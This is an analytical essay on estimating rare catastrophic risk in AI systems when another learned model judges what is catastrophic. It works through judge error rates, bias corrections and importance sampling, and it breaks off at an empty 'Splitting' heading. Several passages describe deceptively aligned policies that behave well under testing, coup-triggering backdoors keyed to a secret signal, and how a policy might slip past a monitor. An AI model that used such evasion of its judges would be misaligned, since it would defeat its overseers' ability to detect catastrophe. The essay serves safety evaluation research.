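# Estimating catastrophic risk when the judge of catastrophe is itself a large learned model

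## The policy, the judge and the two probabilities

Tail-risk estimation for AI systems estimates how often a system will do something catastrophic when it does so too rarely for ordinary testing to catch. The name comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution holds its rare and extreme outcomes. This requires deciding which outputs count as catastrophes. People cannot read the millions of outputs in a serious test, so researchers propose to leave the decision to a second AI model, which also makes mistakes.

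Testers can count how often the second model raises a flag, but they want to know how often the first model causes a catastrophe. Both probabilities may be far below one in a million, and a small value for one does not guarantee a small value for the other.

### The engineering assistant

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem in detail. ARC does theoretical research on AI alignment. Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, posted the piece to the forum LessWrong, where readers debated it.

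ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. Its developers want it never to suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth meets this strict definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though undesirable, does not. A catastrophe detector checks whether each suggested action is catastrophic.

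Developers usually reduce such risks by adversarial training. A red team, acting as an attacker, searches for project descriptions that lead the assistant to make a catastrophic suggestion, and the developers then train the assistant until those descriptions no longer work. ARC objects that this search fails where the behaviour is rarest. Users will send requests that the red team never considered, and some will search harder than the red team did. The assistant might also be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it is malign but behaves well to get through training. Such a system would hold back whenever it recognised a test. But it would presumably misjudge the situation now and then, so there would be a tiny chance of a catastrophic suggestion even under test. ARC wants to estimate that chance without finding an input that produces such a suggestion.

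### Definitions

The policy, M, is the assistant. It maps an input x, here a project description, to an output M(x), here a suggested action. The judge, C, is the detector. C(M(x)) equals 1 when the judge labels the action catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Together they form the composed system C∘M, a single function from project description to verdict. A real judge might need x as well as M(x) as input; ARC omits x only to simplify the notation.

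Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticises current safety evaluations for looking only at which inputs yield harm and ignoring this randomness. The notation can account for it if x includes both the request and the random numbers that the policy uses.

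Every probability here depends on an input distribution, D, which gives the probability of each input. D might describe real customers' requests or the inputs a red team produces. Any procedure for producing inputs defines a distribution, so one can ask how likely it is to cause a catastrophe even if it never has. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, argued that failures too rare for random sampling to find can become much more likely when the inputs shift. A model might, for example, behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

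*Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes a harsher case, which the researcher credits to Paul Christiano, the originator of ARC's theoretical agenda. A hypothetical AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers set as a challenge, and then it attempts a coup. Any distribution that testers choose in advance gives the correct factors practically no chance of appearing, so the risk on that distribution is practically zero. That figure is correct, but it is no help once somebody publishes the factors.

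With D fixed, five quantities describe the situation. In an invented example, the assistant answers ten million requests, and an all-knowing reviewer would find ten catastrophic suggestions among the answers. The judge flags eight of those ten, along with forty harmless suggestions.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, r | Probability that the policy's output really is catastrophic | 10 in 10 million |
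| Flagged probability, p | Probability that the judge labels the output catastrophic | 48 in 10 million |
| Sensitivity, s | Share of truly catastrophic outputs that the judge flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate, f | Share of harmless outputs that the judge flags | about 4 in a million |
| Missed risk, r(1 − s) | Probability that an output is catastrophic and the judge passes it | 2 in 10 million |

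In this example, p is almost five times r, even though the judge seems excellent, because p includes the judge's false alarms as well as the catastrophes it catches.

This creates two separate problems. The first is the numerical problem of estimating p when it is so small that the judge may never flag a catastrophe during testing. The second is determining how far p is from r. Solving one does not solve the other, because even an exact value of p does not show how many catastrophes the judge failed to recognise, and p would be just as hard to estimate if the judge never erred.

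### How far plain counting reaches

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the policy and the judge on many inputs from D and count the flags. Suppose n independent runs produce none. For a given p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on p, known as the rule of three. If p were any larger, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one flag.

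*Low Probability Estimation*, the former ARC researcher's critique, describes a hypothetical team that can do only 10,000 runs. If the judge never flags a run, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, but the team cannot tell whether the real figure is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. The difference matters because companies now deploy these models at a scale that Angell and colleagues estimate at billions of queries a day. With a billion queries a day, a policy exactly at the team's bound would set off the judge 300,000 times. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the team would need three billion runs without a flag, each requiring one call to the policy and one to the judge.

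The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the distribution of interest. Ten thousand paraphrases of one project description are closer to a single trial than to ten thousand independent ones. The bound also applies only to p, and a broken judge that never flagged anything would give the policy the same clean record.

ARC does not require precise estimates, because it expects a deceptive policy to act catastrophically far more often than a benign one. It reasons that catastrophic actions are complex, so a system hardly ever takes one by accident. An estimate too crude to quantify the risk could therefore still distinguish a deceptive policy from a benign one, though how crude it can be depends on the judge.

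### What ARC requires of a judge

ARC has two requirements. The judge must have a reasonable chance of catching anything the policy might output that people would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful policy that almost never triggers the judge. The first requires sensitivity to each kind of catastrophe as well as on average. The second allows many false alarms, as long as a useful policy can avoid them. For example, a judge that flagged every mention of explosives would be acceptable if a good engineering assistant could do its work without mentioning them.

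ARC says it does not know how to build such a judge. Its default plan is to use a weaker AI model that developers already trust, and to give it advantages that compensate for its weakness. The weaker model could have more time than the policy, enough to examine each part of an action in detail. It could also ask the policy what each part is for and check the answers for inconsistencies, run experiments to test the policy's claims, and flag anything it did not understand.

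ARC describes two ways this could fail. First, a much smarter policy might know of catastrophic actions that the weaker model has no chance of recognising, and could take them while appearing benign. Even a small chance of recognition would make this problem much less serious, because the weaker model would still flag a deceptive policy occasionally. Second, some harmless actions might fool the weaker model into raising a flag, just as specially altered pictures easily fool image classifiers. If a benign assistant triggered these false alarms more often than a deceptive assistant was caught, the flags would no longer distinguish the two.

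In the discussion on LessWrong, ARC's side said that a detection probability s as low as one in a million would be acceptable for any particular catastrophe. This allowance is generous, but it makes estimation harder. If s were one in a million, a policy that caused a catastrophe once in every thousand requests would produce a genuine flag only once in a billion requests, and false alarms would have to be rarer still for anyone to notice the genuine flags.

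ARC gives building better judges a low priority because it thinks the search for estimation methods is more likely to fail. That is a reason to focus research on estimation, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular judge.

### A learned judge compared with a written rule

Experiments so far have mostly avoided the issue by using a judge that cannot be wrong. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the rare event is that a language model produces one particular token (a word or a piece of one), which anyone can check. The same holds for a rule such as "the output contains this string". Estimation can still be very hard. *Low Probability Estimation* considers it impossible to estimate reliably how often ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, would write at least a hundred words and end on a specific threat. But nobody would argue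 over whether a given output ended that way. Relative to the rule, s is 1 and f is 0, so p equals r.

A learned judge of "large-scale harm" has no such specification. Its developers can measure s and f only by comparing its verdicts with more reliable judgements, and they may have no real examples of the catastrophes that matter most. The flagged probability is still well defined, because a trained network is a fixed function, and ARC considers this mathematical precision an attraction of the approach. But defining the target this way moves all the vagueness of the word "catastrophe" into the judge.

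A string search takes almost no compute, but a large model that studies an engineering plan may use as much per call as the assistant that wrote the plan, or more. Even a small judge can use much more compute than the policy it checks if it reasons for thousands of steps before answering. If the judge can also search the web, its verdict depends on what it finds there, so an estimate of p has to account for facts that neither network contains.

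### Will the judge be a large neural network?

ARC models the judge as a neural network so that the policy and judge can be analyzed together, layer by layer, as one larger network. A reader on LessWrong asked whether this fits the judge that ARC hopes to have. The analysis suits a network that turns input into output in a single pass, without sampling words or running code. The hoped-for judge would need many passes to question the assistant and tools to run experiments. The reader argued that if ARC gave up those advantages and settled for one pass of a weak model, trusted monitoring would already solve most of the problems at issue. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers trust checks a stronger model's outputs during use.

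ARC's side conceded part of the premise in its reply. In practice, detectors will be neural networks that interact with other things, such as the scientific literature and Python. A network that reasons in writing could still supply every advantage on ARC's list except the experiments. ARC's side argued that monitoring does not give developers a policy they have reason to believe is safe in advance. Monitoring also needs a safe fallback when the judge raises an alarm, and there may not be one. The reader accepted the point about fallbacks.

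They still disagreed about written reasoning. Each time a model writes a word, it turns a smooth set of scores into one definite choice, and methods that track distributions through a network handle that step badly. The reader doubted that any method in ARC's post could show that a judge's long deliberation always ends in "no catastrophe", especially since useful deliberation will raise some naive warnings along the way. The respondent answered that written reasoning probably adds only modest difficulty, because estimation for a single pass is already very hard and will need some grasp of the concepts the network manipulates, and longer reasoning needs roughly the same. For Python programs, the respondent suggested replacing the program's real output with the model's own expectations about it.

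The reader seems to have the stronger argument, at least for now. Hilton reported experiments on transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one to four layers. Those networks are tiny, and the experiments included nothing close to a judge that deliberates and runs code. The harder case may add little to the easier one, but the easier one is unsolved.

### What the judge is for

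How much the judge's errors matter depends on what its verdicts are for. When developers use a judge to measure risk before release, the estimate itself has to be accurate for the inputs that the policy will meet in use. *Low Probability Estimation* is pessimistic about this. Suppose analysis reveals that a model misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide about 8 times in a trillion. If the same few angry people write all such prompts, the figure could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times greater. The correlation depends on who writes the prompts, and the model may contain no information about it. ARC holds that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about such correlations. The critique's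 author finds that reasonable but doubts that it leaves much practical value for ordinary misbehaviour, since a model will rarely contain information about how often users will provoke it.

A judge can also supply a training signal. Developers then train the policy to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, which need not match any real frequency. An attacker searches for input distributions on which the estimate is high, and training lowers it on each one. These distributions can be quite unlike real use. A lower estimate must correspond to a safer policy, even after long training has rewarded the policy for lowering it.

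The judge's remaining use is to block outputs as they appear. ARC sets this aside in its example by assuming that checking every output of the finished assistant would cost too much, and it adds that blocking might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. Where blocking is practical, a flag during use means that a catastrophe has been prevented or a good suggestion lost, whereas a flag in a test before release counts against the policy. The missed risk remains, because it comes from catastrophes the judge doesn't flag. In the invented example, blocking would stop eight of the ten catastrophes, along with forty useful suggestions. If the developers then ran the same judge, with the same verdicts, over everything it had let through, it would flag nothing, even though those outputs would include the other two catastrophes.

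## How the judge's errors change the estimate

A flag has two possible causes: the judge caught a catastrophe, or it mistook a harmless output for one. Catastrophes make up a share r of the policy's outputs, and the judge flags a share s of them, which contributes s·r to the flagged probability. Harmless outputs make up the other 1 − r, and the judge flags a share f of those. Together:

p = s·r + f·(1 − r)

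In the example of the engineering assistant, the first term accounts for the 8 genuine flags in ten million requests and the second for the 40 false alarms. Solving for r gives a way back from the flags to the risk:

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. The formula is exact if p, s and f are exact and the judge flags catastrophes more often than harmless outputs, but in practice testers have only estimates of p, s and f.

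### One catastrophe in a million outputs

Suppose that one output in a million is catastrophic, and that the judge catches 90% of catastrophes and wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. In a million outputs, it raises on average 0.9 correct flags and 100 false ones. The flagged fraction p is therefore 100.9 per million, about a hundred times the true risk, and over 99% of the flags are false, even though the judge is excellent by most standards.

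Pinterest faces a milder version of this problem when it uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method, shows that the relative error of the measured rate is roughly f/r − (1 − s). Misses can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false alarms can inflate it without limit, because f/r grows as violations become rarer. If one view in a thousand breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand, about half of all detections are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping s above a floor. In this example f/r is 1, compared with 100 for the catastrophe judge.

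A judge can score well on common accuracy measures and still raise far more false alerts than true ones when the events it looks for are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it ranked a random attacked run above a random other run 88% of the time. With 2% of runs under attack and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were under attack, the same error rates would produce about 250 false alerts for every true one.

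The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the false alarms, here 100 from 100.9, which leaves 0.9 per million. Dividing by s then gives the true rate of 1 per million. But f is 100 times as large as r, and an error in f causes an almost equal error in r. To get r to within 10%, or 0.1 per million, testers need to know f to within about 10⁻⁷. If they estimate f from m labelled harmless outputs, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(f/m). Setting √(10⁻⁴/m) equal to 10⁻⁷ gives m = 10¹⁰, or ten billion labelled outputs. A reviewer who labelled one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83,000 years.

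The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend shows where the rest of the uncertainty comes from. For n verdicts from the judge, m₀ labelled harmless outputs and m₁ labelled catastrophes, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + r²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

More judge calls shrink the term with n. They require only computing time, although this case needs about ten billion of them too. The term with m₀ is why the ten billion labels are needed. The factor r² makes the term with m₁ tiny, so about eleven real catastrophes would keep its contribution to 10% of r. But testers would have to sample about eleven million outputs to expect eleven catastrophes.

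### Whether a better estimator helps

People could also ignore the judge, label random outputs and count the catastrophes. The standard error is then √(r/m), and reducing it to 10⁻⁷ takes 100 million labels. That is still impractical, but the correction needs 100 times as many, so using even an excellent judge this way is worse than not using one.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge beats direct labelling. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for certification, where developers want to show that a failure rate is below a threshold α. Their test converts α into a threshold on the flagged rate, f + (s − f)·α, and lowers it by a margin for the uncertainty in s and f. When r is tiny and close to α, both conditions reduce to roughly f < s(2s − 1)·r. For a judge that catches 90% of catastrophes, f has to be below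 0.72·r. In the rare case, the judge's f is about 140 times that limit.

The published experiments deal with much more common events. Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a failure threshold of 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge. They also tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's answers. The method kept the chance of certifying a bad model near the chosen 5%, and with a good judge it certified good models more often than direct labelling did. A version given the exact values of s and f always did better still. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and it arises because the judge's errors have to be estimated. They warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

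Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, as intended. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is tolerable for a win rate near one half. On this data, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the correction to do better than using the same labels to measure the win rate directly, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

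Other estimators use the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeds human reviewers on a labelled sample. PPI++ refines this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the theoretical minimum variance for yes-or-no verdicts. On human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, the best methods gave 90% intervals with an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

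This gain nearly vanishes when catastrophes are rare. Even at the minimum variance that Chen and colleagues derive, the one-in-a-million case requires about 99 million random labels, compared with 100 million without a judge. Their simulations covered only true rates of 10% or higher. All these estimators rely on labels for randomly chosen outputs, so people spend almost all their time confirming that unflagged outputs are harmless.

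### Checking the flags and auditing the rest

Testers need far fewer labels if people label only the flagged outputs. To estimate the rate of genuine catches to within 10%, testers need about 100 catches, because the relative standard error of a count of 100 is 10%. That takes about 110 million runs of the policy and judge, which produce about 11,000 flags. One reviewer could check those in five weeks.

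| Approach in the one-in-a-million case | Human labels for a 10% standard error | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 10 billion | true risk, r |
| Random labels, no judge | 100 million | true risk, r |
| Best estimator in Chen and colleagues | about 99 million | true risk, r |
| Rechecking every flag | about 11,000 | caught part only, s·r |

Rechecking the flagged outputs removes the false alarms without anyone having to know f, but it doesn't find the misses. In this case the misses amount to 0.1 per million, spread among nearly a million unflagged outputs. If reviewers audit n random unflagged outputs and find no catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the missed risk, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean audits give a bound of 300 per million, 3,000 times the actual figure. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per million would take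 30 million clean audits.

Even that bound covers only catastrophes that the auditors can recognise. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of these one person had missed a real defect. If auditors recognise only a fraction *a* of the catastrophes they see, the bound weakens to 3/(*a*·*n*).

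People can also mistake an audit's result for the judge's sensitivity, s. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a language model that flagged AI agents' posts for revealing something about their owners. Human reviewers rejected 137 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures that the model had missed among 361 unflagged posts. The paper reports this 1.7% as the false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that contained disclosures. The false negative rate, 1 − s, is the share of all disclosures that the model missed. Calculating s also requires the share of posts that the model flags. With the same audit results, s is lower when the model flags fewer posts. It would be about 84% if the model flagged 10% of all posts, but only about 32% if it flagged 1%.

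### When the judge raises no flags

If the judge flags nothing, p = 0 and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −f/(s − f), where f is the judge's false positive rate and s is its sensitivity. This is zero or negative whatever the true risk is, so a researcher would report zero. That would have been badly wrong in a case Zhang and colleagues found, where an ordering agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch but human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

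In a larger set of 220 conversations, the gate's language model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described trouble with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for either, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate's verdict, because the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The gate's sensitivity to this class of defects was therefore zero, even though its model had often reported such problems. The case concerns one company's agent, and a single analyst established the 23 defects, but it shows that s is a property of the entire judging system, including the code that turns the model's output into a verdict.

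Zhang and colleagues conclude that zero flags put no bound on the true rate without independent human data, which holds as long as s, the share of catastrophes the judge flags, is unknown. Since the flag rate p is at least s·r, the true risk r can't exceed p/s, and after n runs without a flag it is below about 3/(s·n) with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the false alarm rate f, because false alarms can only raise p. Developers who want an upper limit on risk, and can accept a loose one, therefore need only a trustworthy lower limit on s that is above zero.

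### Measuring sensitivity without real catastrophes

Measuring s directly requires showing the judge catastrophic outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample of about ten labelled examples of each type. That many wrong answers to arithmetic questions are easy to collect, but if a policy has never been seen to cause a catastrophe, researchers have to invent the catastrophic examples.

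In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well covert manipulation by chatbots, such as hidden advertising or emotional pressure, can be detected. Real conversations lacked reliable labels, so they instructed two small language models to manipulate users in ten ways and generated responses to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour. The manipulation was overt and contained in a single reply, which the researchers describe as a best case for detection. Simple classifiers still failed when the same kind of manipulation appeared in an unfamiliar context. Their F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell below 0.15 out of 1 for several categories. Language-model judges that did well in controlled tests also failed in a more open setting, and neither larger models nor reasoning models closed the gap.

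A sensitivity measured on invented cases is likely to be too high, because people can invent only cases they can imagine and usually make them recognisable. There is no way to calculate the size of this error. Srivastav and colleagues could confirm that their categories occur in deployed chatbots, but nobody can make that check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The measured value of s also depends on the choice of test cases, because s is an average over different kinds of failure. For the ordering agent, the judge did fairly well on problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. It did very badly on problems that required comparing several turns, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had confirmed. The same judge would have scored much higher on a test set of mostly single-reply problems.

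### Whether the error rates carry over

Every correction relies on error rates estimated from other data. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are the same in the calibration data as in the test, though the proportion of correct answers may differ. In their simulations, only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed accurate when that proportion changed. This is useful for rare events because testers can measure s on a collection made up largely of catastrophes. However, those examples must be as easy for the judge to recognise as the ones the policy would produce.

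*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting for a judge's errors can fail in a comparison of two ordinary models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and a third model judged the answers. The difference s − f, which measures how well a judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

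Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model as a warning sign, because an error in calibration grows in proportion to 1/(s − f). For rare catastrophes, s − f would not reveal how far off the estimate is. The judge in the one-in-a-million case has an s − f of almost 0.9, which looks very good. Suppose the testers measured an f of 100 per million on older outputs, but it is 110 per million on the new policy's outputs. The corrected estimate is then about 12 per million, twelve times the true risk. If f has fallen to 90 per million, the estimate is about −10 per million.

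Changes of this size can have simple causes. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult, so its overall false-alarm rate could triple if only the mix of harmless runs changed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the term "transport failure" for a related case, in which users' prompts stay the same but a new policy answers them in a different style, which changes the judge's errors. The paper's remedy is to check the calibration on a labelled sample from each new policy, and to recalibrate or withhold the estimate if the calibration no longer fits.

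Pinterest goes further and draws its validation sample from the same daily stream it measures. Dobi and colleagues explain that error rates from a conveniently chosen set would mislead if the most-viewed content were also the hardest to judge. They prefer the uncorrected number unless f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the model's disagreement with people grows large enough to look like a real trend.

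Nearly all fresh samples from a policy that rarely causes catastrophes are harmless, so they can keep the estimate of the false-positive rate f up to date, but not the estimate of the sensitivity s. Estimates of s have to come from other policies' failures or from invented ones, even though this policy's failures may be the hardest for the judge to detect. Training the policy on the judge's verdicts can change both rates again.

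### A one-in-a-million chance of detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catching any given catastrophe, because even that should make a deceptive policy more likely to be flagged than a benign one. In a thought experiment about an AI guarding a vault, ARC hopes that a one-in-a-trillion chance of noticing a burglar's tampering could be enough.

If s is one in a million and the deceptive policy makes one attempt per thousand requests, its flagged probability is 10⁻⁹ plus its false-alarm rate, while the benign policy's is just its false-alarm rate. The deceptive policy therefore scores higher only if its false-alarm rate is less than 10⁻⁹ below the benign policy's, or above it. If f is about 10⁻⁴, that margin is one part in 100,000 of the false-alarm rate. An ordinary difference in writing style could easily exceed it, so a deceptive policy that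 phrased its harmless answers a little more carefully could look safer than the benign one.

ARC's requirement that a useful policy almost never trigger the judge therefore has to mean less than once in a billion outputs. Calculating the probability of a flag, p, from the networks' internal structure, as ARC wants to do, would avoid waiting for a billion requests to see one flag, but even an exact calculation would include the false alarms. ARC also can no longer count on crude estimates being enough, because a sensitivity of one in a million shrinks the gap in p between deceptive and benign policies a millionfold without reducing the false alarms.

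An absolute safety claim is even harder to support. Because the true risk r can be as large as p/s, showing that it is below one in a billion would require a flagged probability p below 10⁻¹⁵. Showing this by counting alone would take 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a flag, or more than 8,000 years at a billion runs a day.

The assumed attempt rate of one in a thousand may not hold during testing either. *Where did D go*, a reply to ARC's proposal, describes an attacker who uses a secret signal, like the factors of RSA-2048, to trigger the behaviour. The tested inputs would then produce no genuine flags, however sensitive the judge was.

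ARC is right to ask for a minimum chance of detection for each catastrophe separately, because a judge can have a high average detection rate and still miss every catastrophe of one kind. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of plans for explosives but none of the bridge designs with a hidden fatal flaw. On a test set with 99 explosives plans for every flawed bridge design, its measured sensitivity is 89%. A policy that sabotages only bridge designs adds nothing to p, even if it does so in every answer.

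Testing could hardly establish that a judge's chance of catching a given kind of catastrophe is one in a million and not zero. Testers would need about a million examples of each kind to expect a single catch, and they have none of the kinds that nobody has thought of. A judge that uses no randomness either always flags a given output or never does, so any chance of a catch has to come from variation in how a policy carries out the same catastrophe. If the policy always uses one version that the judge passes, its chance of being caught is zero.

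## Estimating by sampling how often the judge fires

Counting flags is impractical when the flagged probability p is tiny. Statisticians and physicists faced the same problem with other rare events long before language models existed. One of their solutions, importance sampling, makes flags artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Splitting breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Extreme-value forecasting takes the highest risks seen in a small test and extrapolates their pattern to a larger number of runs. These methods treat the composed system C∘M as a black box, or nearly one, because they need samples and scores but little understanding of what happens inside the networks.

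### Importance sampling

Let y stand for one run, meaning an input together with the policy's output, and let P(y) be its probability. The flagged probability p is then the sum of P(y)·C(y) over all runs, where C(y) is the judge's verdict. Instead of drawing runs from P, testers draw them from a proposal Q, a distribution under which flags are common. Each run gets a weight, P(y)/Q(y), which is small if the proposal produces that run much more often than the policy does. After k draws, the estimate is

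p̂ = (1/k) · Σ [P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)] · C(yᵢ)

A flagged run y is sampled with probability Q(y) and weighted by P(y)/Q(y), so Q cancels and the average is p. This holds for any proposal that gives nonzero probability to every flagged run the policy can produce.

Suppose p is one in a million and half of all runs drawn from the proposal are flagged, with each flagged run 500,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the policy. Each flagged run then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 50 of 100 draws are flagged, the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 100, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Counting flags in runs drawn from the policy would take 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

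With real proposals, weights can vary enormously from one answer to the next, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The weight of a written answer is a product with one factor for every token, so small differences between the policy and the proposal build up. If the policy's probability for each token is 2% below the proposal's, a 500-token answer has a weight of 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

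A proposal can also miss part of the risk without any visible sign. Suppose the judge flags two kinds of run, each occurring with probability one in a million, and the proposal makes only the first kind common. A thousand draws will almost certainly include none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true value. It will still look precise, because the sampled weights are similar.

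### Searching for inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. These models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model producing one particular token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) model calls. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (about 65,000).

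One of the two importance-sampling methods calculates which input tokens tend to raise the target's score and samples those tokens more often at each position. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat two methods that extrapolated from the networks' internal values.

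Importance sampling still has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen hash, although the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Testers face the same obstacle with a policy triggered by a secret signal.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the policy

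Angell and colleagues instead hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse, and added no jailbreak (a trick to get around the refusal). The judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of them.

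Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the same model. They average the model's internal activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and take the difference as a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they mix some of the original model's probabilities into each choice of token and switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every token after the switch contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

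For five safety-trained models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The researchers also tested the method on flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. It worked for both and helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

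These comparisons can confirm only probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ and above, because 10,000 samples will seldom contain anything rarer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a flagged answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to check by counting. A harmless-looking change of wording raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times as high. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, including this one. Plain sampling confirmed that wording matters, since within 100 answers Llama-3.1-8B gave a flagged answer to 11% of a sample of the original requests, but to 61% when they used the worst rewording of each. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

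Steering requires access to the model's weights. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's completions. They choose a score φ(y) and sample from a tilted distribution proportional to P(y)·e^(λφ(y)), where a larger λ favours higher scores more strongly. Because they can't draw from this distribution directly, they start with one text and repeatedly cut it at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that produces the tilted distribution in the long run. They then combine the samples from several values of λ.

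The researchers tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that a readability formula rates as very difficult. With about 400 million generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number of tokens. Some estimates of the smallest probabilities still changed by almost 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so those are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

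### Splitting

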